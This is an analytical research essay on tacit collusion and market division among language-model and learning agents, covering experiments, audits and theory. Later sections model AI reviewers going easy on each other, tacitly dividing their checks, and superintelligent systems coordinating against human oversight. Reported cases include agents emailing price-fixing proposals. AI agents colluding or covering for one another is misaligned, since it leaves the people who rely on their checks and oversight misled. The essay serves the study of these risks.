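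It is also unclear how much the division hurt buyers. The scores do not include prices. A run counts as severe if either firm puts more than about 84 per cent of its output into one product. Two firms that each made 80 units of their cheaper product and 5 of the other would therefore get the highest score, although buyers would be better off than under ordinary competition.

The profits provide a rough check. One of the published notices is from round 25, so the runs lasted at least that long. Without a rule, the two firms together therefore earned at most 3,193 per round, compared with 2,889 at the Nash level and 3,600 at the monopoly level. The collusion index was at most 0.43, and it was negative if the runs lasted 28 rounds or more.

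A rule against concentration could penalize strong competition. If these firms set prices instead of quantities, the cheaper producer of each product would charge just under 50 and make every sale. The HHI would be 1, but buyers would pay much less than the 63.33 they pay at the Nash equilibrium when firms compete on quantity.

The written ban may have had so little effect partly because it was hard to follow. It barred firms from specialising but also required them to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit, which involve some specialisation when costs are unequal. An instruction to avoid collusion is easier to follow when each seller has only one product and can comply by charging less, as the GPT-5-mini sellers did in Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment.

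### Groups that can exchange messages

Some experiments have given larger groups of language models the chance to divide markets while allowing them to communicate. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 runs of Andon Labs' vending competition, each simulating a year. Typically four agents ran machines at the same location and served the same customers. They could email one another individually, and their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited collusion.

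The agents sent 2,583 emails, and a language model classified 325 of them (12.6 per cent) as containing false claims, manipulation, threats or collusion. About 21 per cent of those, or about 68 emails, were mainly collusive. The collusion category includes proposals to fix prices or limit output as well as proposals to divide products, customers or territory, and Li and colleagues do not report how many emails proposed market division.

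The count of collusive emails may be too low, because an email that both proposed collusion and made a demonstrably false claim could count only as a false claim. In a check of 50 emails, the classifier also caught only four of the seven that a human reader flagged.

In the example that Li and colleagues print, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and told the recipient that it had already discussed coordination with two other sellers. Messages between pairs of agents can therefore draw a whole group into an arrangement. But Li and colleagues classified what agents wrote and did not test whether they divided the products on sale, so the study would miss an agent that stopped stocking water because a rival sold it, without saying so.

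A LessWrong post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes auctions with three sellers and three buyers in which agents could exchange messages. Some groups took turns making the profitable trades. The agents arranged this explicitly, as did the students who agreed, after a short conversation, to return to their home markets. This shows that three agents can divide a market when they can communicate, but not that they could do so without communicating.

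### Testing more than two agents

Both controlled experiments on tacit division used only pairs of agents, and *Institutional AI* leaves groups of three or more to future work. Deshpande and Jacobson tested markets with five firms, but only one product. A search found no experiment that varies the number of language-model agents in a market-division game.

Such an experiment could use groups of two, three, four and five agents, with as many products as agents so that each could take one. In the main runs, every agent should have the same cost for every product, which keeps the critical discount factor for division between 0.67 and 0.69 for all four group sizes. If larger groups divided the products less often, the likely cause would be difficulty settling who takes which product, since the incentive to keep to a division would hardly have changed. A second set of runs with costs of 49 and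 50 would test whether a small cost difference is enough of a cue to remove that difficulty.

The researchers would have to change the existing set-up in two ways. They should not suggest in the instructions that making none of a product may be profitable, and they should remove the limit of 100 units per firm, because it would make divisions in larger groups look more stable than they are. With four agents and all costs at 50, for example, a firm selling 50 units at home would do best to add 25 in each of the other three markets, but the limit would rule out the total of 125.

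For each run, the researchers should record prices, the HHI of each product, and whether every agent ended with a different main product. They should compare the results with what random choice would produce, since agents choosing at random would all end with different main products in 50 per cent of runs with two agents but only 4 per cent with five. Distinguishing a division rate of 50 per cent from one of 20 per cent would take about 40 runs per group size.

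Theory and the experiments with people both suggest that market division would drop most between two agents and three, because three identical firms all have to withdraw before any of them gains. Separate runs could add a third agent to a pair that had already divided two products, to test whether the newcomer breaks up the division.

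## Telling an enforced arrangement from a habit

In the experiments on market division, agents never returned to a product they had dropped, so nobody knows whether their rivals would have retaliated or done nothing. As long as every agent keeps to its own part of the market, prices and quantities are the same in either case.

High prices are just as ambiguous. Suppose two sellers both charge 1.81 in the market that Calvano and colleagues built, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each may avoid cutting its price because it expects the other to punish a cut. But they may also be following a fixed rule for adding a margin to cost, or have tried low prices too rarely to learn that undercutting is profitable, or have misjudged how buyers respond to prices.

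The right remedy depends on the cause. A seller that has misjudged demand will cut its price once someone corrects the estimate, but a seller that fears retaliation already knows that a cut would win customers. The cause also matters for the effect of the number of sellers, because the critical discount factor is calculated on the assumption that sellers punish cheating.

### The dispute over artefacts of learning

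Some economists think that the high prices that learning programs set are mostly a by-product of how the programs learn. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that operate batteries and found that they quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. They argue that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. A program that tries a low price only in bad rounds will record it as unprofitable and stop charging it, so it never corrects the error.

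In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel at first saw "no immediate reason for alarm" in the results on Q-learning. In the journal version, they argue that the programs learn to collude only over timescales too long to matter to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 rounds away counts for less than 1 per cent of its value, yet Calvano and colleagues' programs took 850,000 rounds to learn. The experiments also require competitors to use the same algorithm.

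Slow learning is a good reason to doubt that firms using such programs would reach this point, but it does not explain how the programs behave once trained. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other punished the cut. We would not expect punishment from a program that had merely failed to learn about low prices.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the test and found that the other Q-learner cut its price by 1.3 times as much as the cheater had. Programs that considered only the current round showed no clear response. However, the forward-looking programs also cut their prices after a forced price rise, which takes no customers from anyone. Epivent and Lambin reported the same pattern in 2024. The programs seem to react to any departure from the usual prices, not specifically to cheating, but this is still enough to make cheating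 unprofitable.

The critics' explanation does fit another market that Tran and Yu studied. Two traders privately learn what an asset is worth and place orders. Large orders move the price against both traders, so they earn more together if each orders less, like firms that restrict output. Q-learners ended at 0.86 on a scale where 0 is the Nash level of trading and 1 is the level that maximises joint profit. But when one trader was made to order more for one round, the other did not respond, and the larger order increased the first trader's profit.

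Traders that ignored the future restricted their trading even more, with an index of 1.24, and a program with no rival also traded too little. Random orders from others in the market sometimes made large orders lose money, and the programs then stopped placing large orders too soon. Tran and Yu removed this bias with a method from Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in which the program also updates its estimates for orders it did not place, and the index fell to −0.10. The same kind of program had therefore learned to punish in one market but only developed a bias in the other.

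### High prices from a mistaken demand curve

Sellers can also reach high prices with a much simpler method than Q-learning. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) models firms that estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, charge the price that looks most profitable, and update the estimate. The firms ignore their rivals' prices.

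Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each sells 1 − (own price) + 0.5 × (rival's price). The Nash price is 0.67 and the monopoly price is 1. One firm's records show sales of 0.70 at a price of 0.60, and 0.65 at a price of 0.70. The line through these two points is

sales = 1 − 0.5 × price,

and the most profitable price on that line is 1, the monopoly price.

The firm has overlooked that its rival also raised its price from 0.60 to 0.70, which led some of the rival's customers to buy from the firm instead. If the rival had stayed at 0.60, the firm's sales at the higher price would have been only 0.60. Its demand line would have been 1.3 − price, and its best price 0.65. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. Whenever rivals' prices rise and fall with the firm's own, buyers appear less sensitive to price than they are.

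Baek and colleagues show that prices can start to move together even if the firms begin by experimenting independently. If all the firms start with low prices, each finds that a somewhat higher price would be more profitable, so they all raise their prices at about the same time. Because their records now include prices rising together, demand looks less sensitive to price, and the firms raise prices further. If they all start with high prices, they lower them together, and the same bias stops the fall before prices reach the Nash level.

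When all the firms start from the same average price and experiment very little, the long-run result depends on that starting price. Firms that start below the Nash price or above the monopoly price end at the monopoly price, and firms that start in between stay where they are. More random experimentation brings prices closer to the Nash level, because it gives each firm more evidence about the effect of its own price, separate from what its rivals do.

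Both firms keep charging 1 because each estimates that a cut would lose money. In fact, either could raise its profit by 12.5 per cent by charging 0.75. The other has no plan to punish a cut, so the prices don't depend on a threat.

### Forcing one seller to cheat

Tran and Yu designed an audit to distinguish such cases from enforced collusion. They let a market run, save it, and make a copy that includes every agent's history and notes. In the copy, they lower one seller's price for a single round, then let both versions continue. Both use the same random numbers, so ideally any later difference between them comes from the price cut.

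Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the audit forces one of them to cut its price by 10 per cent, to 1.63. If the other seller charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is 0.18/0.18 = 1.

Cutting prices after a rival does is not enough to show punishment, because a seller that cares only about the current round also has a reason to charge less when its rival becomes cheaper. At these prices, its most profitable price would fall by about 43 per cent of the rival's cut, or 0.08. The audit therefore tests whether the response is clearly larger than that and whether the rival's cut was profitable.

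In this example, the price cut earns the cheater an extra 0.18 of a round's Nash profit. If the rival fully matches the cut by charging 1.63 in the next round, when the cheater is back at 1.81, the cheater loses 0.42 after discounting. One round of matching therefore turns the gain into a net loss of 0.24.

Tran and Yu also multiplied all costs and prices by ten, which should not change how far sellers collude. Before the change, a small language model that had trained against copies of itself added 0.50 to its cost, close to the Nash markup of 0.47. It still added 0.50 afterward, when the Nash markup was 4.73, so it had learned a fixed number rather than a pricing strategy.

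### Equal profits with and without enforcement

Of the nine language models that Tran and Yu tested as sellers without extra training, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a forced 10 per cent cut almost exactly, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have matched 37 per cent of it. But only two of its eight runs settled at prices typical of a cartel, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. In one of those two runs, the researchers kept the prices and notes but told the model that only the current round counted. It then matched 40 per cent of a cut, about as much as a seller maximising current profit would.

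The models' statements were a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Some open models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of theirs but never retaliated. Sellers in *Who Leads and Who Collects* also seldom retaliated once prices had settled.

Price records were also weak evidence of enforcement. Fish and colleagues had treated GPT-4's tendency to follow its rival's previous price as evidence of punishment. But when Tran and Yu told an open model to consider only the current round, it showed the same tendency about twice as strongly.

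The clearest contrast came from two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, trained by reinforcement learning to earn more profit. One trained against a rival that always copied its last price, and it learned to keep its price high because the rival would match any cut a round later. The other trained against a rival that often undercut it, and it learned to copy the rival's last price.

Tran and Yu then paired each version with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged 2.00, twice their cost, and earned about one and a half times the Nash profit. In the pair trained against the copying rival, when one seller was forced to cut its price by 10 per cent, the other did not respond, and the first gained 0.39 of a round's Nash profit. These models had learned to avoid price cuts that a rival would punish, but had not learned to punish cuts themselves. In the pair trained against the undercutting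 rival, the other seller matched the cut in full, and the seller that cut first lost 0.18.

This enforcement was weak. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and in the run that Tran and Yu describe most fully, price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. The pricing audit also covered only two sellers at a time, and a one-round price cut could fail to expose an agent that retaliates only after repeated cheating. Still, a regulator with the prices and profits of the two pairs could not have told them apart.

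### Mapping a program's responses

Copying a whole market is easy in a laboratory but difficult for a regulator. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose a check that needs only the price each program would charge after any given set of prices. The programs must stop learning first so that these responses stay fixed.

With two firms and three prices, there are nine possible pairs of prices. The auditor draws a point for each pair and an arrow from it to the pair the programs would choose next. If the programs compete, all nine arrows can point directly to the pair of low prices. In a typical collusive graph, a pair of high prices has an arrow to itself, and the only other arrow to it comes from the pair of low prices. From any other pair, the programs must go through low prices first, as a punishment. This includes the pairs reached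 by raising a price, so the Q-learners' reaction to price rises is compatible with a collusive strategy.

The auditor can therefore look for a bottleneck, a single point through which most paths run, and count the arrows that lead directly to the resting point. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices each, the collusion index correlated at 0.67 with the size of the bottleneck and at −0.67 with the number of direct arrows.

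An authority would need a way to query the programs and proof that they are the ones the firms use. It would not need the source code, the training data, past prices or an estimate of demand. A suspicious graph would only be a reason to investigate further, because Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cut-off and its shape does not show whether the resting price is high. The method also misses arrangements in which a single price cut ends collusion for good.

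This audit gets much harder with more competitors. With 15 prices and a memory of one round, there are 225 possible situations for two firms and 759,375 for five. Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested only pairs. A language model that reads 100 rounds of prices and its own notes has far too many possible situations to list, and it may respond differently each time it gets the same input.

### What adding agents changes when nobody punishes

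In the theory, an extra competitor changes what a firm gains by cheating and what it loses when the others retaliate. An agent that follows a habit takes neither into account, so it may behave the same way however many rivals it has. Measured collusion can change even if its behavior doesn't, because collusion is measured against the Nash and monopoly levels, which depend on the number of competitors.

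The table shows this for two of the habits Tran and Yu's models learned. It gives the collusion index in Calvano and colleagues' market, where each unit costs the seller 1, if every seller charges the same fixed price. The figures are calculations, not experimental results.

| Sellers | Everyone adds 0.50 to cost | Everyone charges twice cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
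| 4 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.97 |

Two sellers that each add 0.50 to their cost appear to collude three times as much when a third joins, although neither has changed its price. When sellers charge twice their cost, five appear to collude as fully as two.

The index can also fall for no strategic reason. In the trading market, each copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano traded almost exactly as much against two rivals as against one, but the index dropped from 1.39 to 0.64. Someone who saw only the index could wrongly conclude that adding a third trader had reduced collusion.

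When the cause is a mistaken demand curve, more firms may not help at all. In Baek and colleagues' model, firms that start from the same average price end at the same price whether there are two of them or ten. If they start from different prices, the result depends on how closely those prices cluster. Suppose two firms pick starting prices at random and all the others start between them. With the demand curve from the example, the chance that the starting prices lead to prices above the Nash level is at least 37.5 per cent with two firms, 40 per cent with three and 42 per cent with ten. If every firm instead picked its starting price at random from the whole range, starting prices that meet Baek and colleagues' condition would quickly become rare as firms were added.

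Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 rental homes in the Boston area, each with its own independent landlord. The median rent ended above the Nash level for most of the starting points they tried. No one would expect anywhere near 801 sellers to sustain a tacit threat, though the simulation does not show that Boston's actual landlords behave like the simulated ones.

Additional agents can still help if some of them behave differently. Suppose each seller has an independent 20 per cent chance of being one that experiments with lower prices. Then 36 per cent of pairs and 67 per cent of groups of five would include at least one such seller. Copies of the same model probably share habits, so adding more copies would help much less.

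### A forced-entry test for divided markets

Tran and Yu's method could be adapted to market division by forcing an agent to enter its rival's market. The two-product market with costs of 40 and 50 would suit this test. Once two agents had kept to one product each for about ten rounds, the researcher would copy the run. In the copy, one agent would have to sell 20 units of the other's product for one round, on top of its usual 60 units of its own. The extra sales would earn it 200. After that round, it would make its own decisions again.

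Punishment would be easier to recognise here than in a pricing market. A resident firm that cared only about current profit, and expected the intruder to stay, would reduce its home output from 60 units to 50. It would have no new reason to enter the intruder's home market, because the intrusion does not change what it can earn there. If the resident enters that market in the copy but not in the original, this suggests retaliation. Selling 20 units there would lower the price from 70 to 60 and cost the intruder 600 in one round, three times what the intrusion earned.

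The resident would also earn 200 from those sales, so it might only be copying a profitable move. To check this, the researcher could make another copy in which the 20 units come from an outside firm with no market of its own. If the resident responded by entering the other agent's market, it would not be punishing anyone, since that agent had done nothing.

If the resident does not retaliate and the intruder keeps selling, the intruder has found a profit it had overlooked, so the division lasted only because nobody had tested it. If the intruder withdraws even though it was not punished, it is probably following a habit or a notion of fairness.

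The test would need many repetitions if the models run on a company's servers. When Tran and Yu copied markets without forcing any change, the two versions gave identical answers 94 to 98 per cent of the time with models run on their own computers, but only 23 to 45 per cent with models run through OpenAI's service.

With three or more agents, the test would also show which ones retaliate. This matters because, when a firm can invade only one market at a time, extra firms make a division easier to sustain only if they also retaliate against intrusions into other firms' markets. If no agent retaliates, something other than fear of retaliation keeps the agents apart.

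## From a few sellers to a few AI reviewers

Suppose two AI agents write code for the same product and check each other's work. The developer gives an agent points when it reports a real bug and deducts points when the other agent reports a bug in its code. If agent A reports a bug in B's code, A gains points and B loses them, much as a firm that cuts its price gains customers at its rival's expense. If neither reports anything, both avoid deductions, but the bugs remain in the software people use.

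| In a market | Among reviewers |
|---|---|
| Cutting the price | Reporting a fault in another agent's work |
| Sharing a high price | Mutual leniency |
| A territory | A task, or a class of error such as security flaws |
| Staying out of a rival's territory | Not checking what another agent usually checks |
| Retaliation | Reporting the other agent's faults in return |
| Profit | Whatever the developer's scoring rewards |
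| The consumer | The person relying on the checks |

Buyers can see the price they pay, but when AI reviewers report no faults, the person relying on them can't tell whether the work is sound or the reviewers stayed silent. To measure leniency, a researcher has to know which faults the work contains, which usually means planting them.

### Assigned and tacit division of labour

Market division usually harms buyers, but developers often want AI reviewers to divide their work. One agent might look for security flaws while another checks calculations. The developer who assigned these jobs knows that only one agent checks for each kind of error, and can add a second where mistakes would be serious.

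A tacit division is more dangerous because the developer doesn't know about it. Suppose the developer has told both agents to check everything, and each catches 70 per cent of the faults it looks for. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 9 per cent of faults (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91 per cent. If each agent gradually leaves half the classes of error to the other, together they catch only 70 per cent, while the developer still believes that both check everything.

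Specialising might make each agent better at its own half. If the catch rate rose to 90 per cent, the total caught would hardly change. But if one agent got worse, the other could not expose the decline, because it would no longer be checking for the same faults.

The developer could look for such a division by calculating the HHI for each class of error from each agent's share of the valid reports. With two agents, an HHI of 0.5 means that they report equally many errors of that class, and an HHI of 1 means that one agent reports them all. As with firms whose costs differ, the developer would need to compare the HHI with the value expected without any division, because an agent that is better at finding security flaws will report more of them even if the other is trying just as hard.

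### A model of mutual leniency

An illustrative model with assumed payoffs gives a critical discount factor for reviewers too. In each round, every agent commits one fault that its reviewers can see. A reviewer earns b for reporting a fault, and an agent whose fault is reported loses l, where l > b.

If two agents both stay silent, each earns 0. An agent that reports the other earns b once. From the next round on, the other reports too, so each earns b − l per round. Mutual leniency therefore lasts if

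b ≤ (l − b) × δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ b/l. If being reported costs four times what a report earns, the threshold is 0.25, half of what two price-setting firms need to share a market.

Now suppose that n agents all review one another, and that agents who report the same fault share the reward. An agent that breaks the silence alone reports n − 1 faults and earns (n − 1)b. After that, everyone reports everything. Each agent gets a share of b/(n − 1) for each of n − 1 faults, or b in total, and loses l for its own fault. The threshold becomes

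δ ≥ (n − 1)b/((n − 2)b + l).

The table gives thresholds for l = 4b. In the third and fourth columns, every agent that reports a fault gets the full b. The fault's author loses l only once in the third column, however many agents report it, but loses l for every report in the fourth.

| Agents that review one another | Shared reward, one penalty | Full reward each, one penalty | Full reward each, a penalty per report |
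|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

If each fault carries a single penalty, adding reviewers makes leniency harder to sustain, because an agent that starts reporting has more faults to report. If every report brings its own penalty, the loss from retaliation grows as fast as the gain from reporting, so adding reviewers makes no difference. Bernheim and Whinston likewise found that meeting in more markets makes no difference for identical firms.

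Adding agents in fixed pairs doesn't help either, because the threshold depends on how many agents can report each fault. Ten agents in five pairs are five separate groups of two, each with a threshold of 0.25. If two agents review each piece of work and each agent reviews the work of two others, the threshold is 0.40 in a group of ten, the same as in a group of three, provided that everyone starts reporting once the silence breaks.

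Larger penalties for faults make leniency easier to sustain, since the agents have more to gain by protecting one another. When the penalty is ten times the reward for a report (l = 10b), the threshold for two agents falls to 0.10. Larger rewards make leniency harder to sustain, but a developer can't safely raise the reward above the penalty, because two agents could then profit by making faults for each other to find.

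Careful agents also have less reason to be lenient. If an agent makes a reportable fault in only one round in ten, the threshold for two agents rises from 0.25 to 0.77, because retaliation is rarely possible. Bulk purchases of vaccines deter collusion for a similar reason.

Academics who review each other's papers face similar incentives. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) uses repeated game theory to model how two strangers start colluding as peer reviewers. Such reviewers can recruit one another openly, so their collusion need not be tacit. In the simulations of *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), a growing pool of reviewers gives some protection against collusion when papers are assigned at random, but the protection fails when reviewers can bid for papers, because colluders can then choose each other's work.

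### Leaving the report to someone else

So far, reporting a fault has been to the reviewer's advantage. It may instead burden the reviewer, for example by using computing time to confirm and document the fault, while all the reviewers benefit once somebody reports it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this kind of situation, in which one volunteer is enough to provide a benefit for everyone.

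Let the report cost the reviewer c and be worth v to every reviewer, with v larger than c. A reviewer who expects another to report should stay silent and save the cost. A reviewer who expects silence from the others should report. If all the reviewers behave alike, in equilibrium each stays silent with a probability q at which reporting and silence pay equally well:

c = v × qⁿ⁻¹.

The left side is the cost of reporting. The right side is a silent reviewer's expected loss, which is v times the probability that none of the other n − 1 reviewers reports. The probability that nobody reports is qⁿ, which equals c/v raised to the power n/(n − 1).

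The table assumes that the cost is a fifth of the benefit. In the last column, each reviewer independently notices only half of the faults.

| Reviewers | Each one reports a fault it has seen | Nobody reports, if all see the fault | Nobody reports, if each sees half of the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 42% | 12% | 11.7% |
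| 5 | 33% | 13% | 13.4% |

The second column applies when all the reviewers see the fault. If reviewers never miss a fault, a single reviewer is best because it can't leave the reporting to another. If they miss half the faults, adding a second and third reviewer helps a lot, since they may notice what the others overlooked. A fourth adds little, and a fifth makes the result slightly worse.

Experiments with people support only part of this theory. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments show each person volunteering less often in a larger group, but typically do not show larger groups failing more often. The predicted rise from 4 to 13 per cent may therefore be too pessimistic. The experiments also count against economist Mancur Olson's broader claim, quoted in *Let George Do It*, that larger groups are less likely to provide even a minimal amount of something that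 benefits all their members.

The game has other equilibria, in which one reviewer always reports and the rest never do. That reviewer reports because nobody else will, and the others save the effort. If different reviewers take on different classes of error this way, they have tacitly divided the labour. This division doesn't depend on retaliation, so it can last however impatient the agents are. Each agent needs only some way of knowing what the others usually cover, such as a shared list of past reports. This seems a more likely route to tacit division among reviewers than the fear of retaliation that keeps firms out of each other's territories.

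A developer can avoid the volunteer's dilemma by rewarding every agent that reports a fault, even if others report the same one, as long as the reward outweighs the burden of reporting. This reward also makes mutual leniency harder to sustain, but it gives agents a reason to submit duplicate or doubtful reports.

### Copies and shared blind spots

Reviewers that report everything they notice can still all miss the same fault, and this is most likely when they are copies of one model. Adding a second copy doesn't help if both get the same input and the model chooses its words without randomness, because both will write the same review.

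A model's output normally varies somewhat at random, so a second review by the same model does find a few new faults. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had probably written the pieces, found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. The records of the same-model reviews were also incomplete.

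A standard formula from survey statistics converts a group of reviewers with related errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the average correlation between two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. Averaging the verdicts of n independent reviewers divides the variance by n, and the formula shows how much of that benefit remains when errors are correlated. Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Adding reviewers can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 at this correlation.

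*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges, and the first five accounted for 90 per cent of that. Adding more similar judges could not raise the count above about 2.6. An error meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, so some shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

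Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured correlations among 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked product data, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured them among forecasts by three models. The effective number for the forecasters is calculated here from the published correlation.

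| Reviewers | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli, nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, three forecasters | 0.77 | 1.2 |

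A higher effective number doesn't always mean better decisions. Hossain and colleagues found that the majority vote of their three leading models was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for the mixed group of eleven, because the small models made many more errors.

When reviewers look for faults, one correct report can be enough, so how often all of them are wrong at once matters more than the majority vote. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Between two and three independent judges with the same average error rate would all be wrong about as often as Kohli's nine were, so the effective number is a fair guide in this case.

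### Does a different provider help?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a measure of similarity that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random.

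Studies disagree about how much it helps to use models from different providers. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Among leading models, Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between Google's Gemini models (0.40) as between models from different providers (0.42). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07.

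Even a real fall in correlation may do little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If each reviewer misses a share p of the faults, both miss the same fault with probability

p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

The two reviewers in the earlier example each missed 30 per cent of faults. With a correlation of 0.36, both miss the same 16.6 per cent of faults. If using a reviewer from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, that share falls to 14.5 per cent. Cutting each reviewer's miss rate to 25 per cent while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it further, to 13 per cent.

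Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations within and across model families, using one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, compared with 8.9 per cent for two models from different families. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A developer choosing a second reviewer should therefore consider its accuracy before its provider.

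Correlated errors also strengthen the case for assigning each reviewer its own share of the work. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the two reviewers that each catch 70 per cent of faults would together catch 79 per cent, compared with 91 per cent if their errors were independent. Dividing the work would then catch more faults than having both check everything if specialising raised each reviewer's catch rate above 79 per cent.

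The correlations come mostly from short questions with fixed answers, and reviewers may differ more on longer tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check whether agents' work met a list of requirements. The models' errors overlapped by an average of only 16 per cent on research tasks and 21 per cent on coding tasks. If overlap means the share of a pair's combined errors that both models made, and each model was wrong on 20 per cent of items, the correlations would be about 0.10 and 0.18. Three such reviewers would then count as about 2.5 independent reviewers for research and 2.2 for coding. The overlap in coding may be low partly because GPT-5.4 was unusually strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements.

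An AI reviewer can appear lenient when it makes the same errors as the model it reviews. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 per cent for a more accurate Llama model. The test offered no reward for favouring a model from the same family, so the more likely explanation is that the two Qwen models shared some wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also find that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves because of shared errors. Rewarding judges for reporting errors would not correct this, because they can't report errors they fail to detect.

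Some shared errors can be found without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check found 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors in their written answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

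### Can many capable systems be kept from colluding?

Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2022 that several superintelligent systems would not inevitably collude and act as one, because developers can choose conditions under which collusion fails. He first made this case in a 2019 report and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Collusion is harder when there are many systems, they differ from one another and have opposing tasks, their communication is limited, and they can't observe one another's repeated decisions or remember earlier ones.

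He proposes that some systems suggest plans, others criticise them, and people choose among them. Any critic might expose a deceptive plan, so collusion works only if all of them take part. Two copies of a model that regularly review each other's work and share a log would meet most of the conditions he warns about.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, expects arrangements in which AI systems check one another to stop working once the systems are capable enough. He thinks 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and not with humanity. They could do this without any history of dealings, by reasoning about each other's code. In his example, a system that secretly wants to make staples designs a powerful technology, and another that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the design. The designer could commit itself to sharing the universe with any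 checker that approves the design. A checker that can verify this commitment has a reason to approve.

This would change the result of the leniency model, even if two agents meet only once and so cannot retaliate. An agent that takes the other's choice as fixed gains b by reporting, whatever the other does. But if each agent is sure that the other will choose as it does, they can either both stay silent and earn 0 or both report and earn b − l, which is a loss, so silence is better. The comparison is the same for any number of agents that share the reward, so neither their patience nor their number would matter. Copies of one model might reason this way without reading any code, because each expects the others to think alike.

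Yudkowsky says that agents of human-level intelligence can't verify such a commitment, so his argument gives little reason to expect this form of coordination from weaker systems. He and Drexler disagree about much more capable ones. Drexler would give each system too little information about the others to coordinate. Yudkowsky doubts that people can foresee all the options open to a system more intelligent than they are, which would make it hard to know that the systems had no way to coordinate.

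No experiment can settle that yet. The measured correlations weaken one part of Drexler's case, because systems from different companies may be less diverse than they seem. Systems can share errors without coordinating, but developers would still have to measure diversity instead of assuming it. Mixing providers also did not reliably reduce collusion among language-model sellers.

### Where reviewers are least like sellers

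A seller earns a profit from every sale, but a developer often scores reviewers only during training. Once a model is in use and no longer learning, b and l may both be zero, and the leniency threshold has no meaning. The model could still be lenient if training had rewarded silence. Tran and Yu's sellers similarly kept prices high even when nobody would have punished a price cut.

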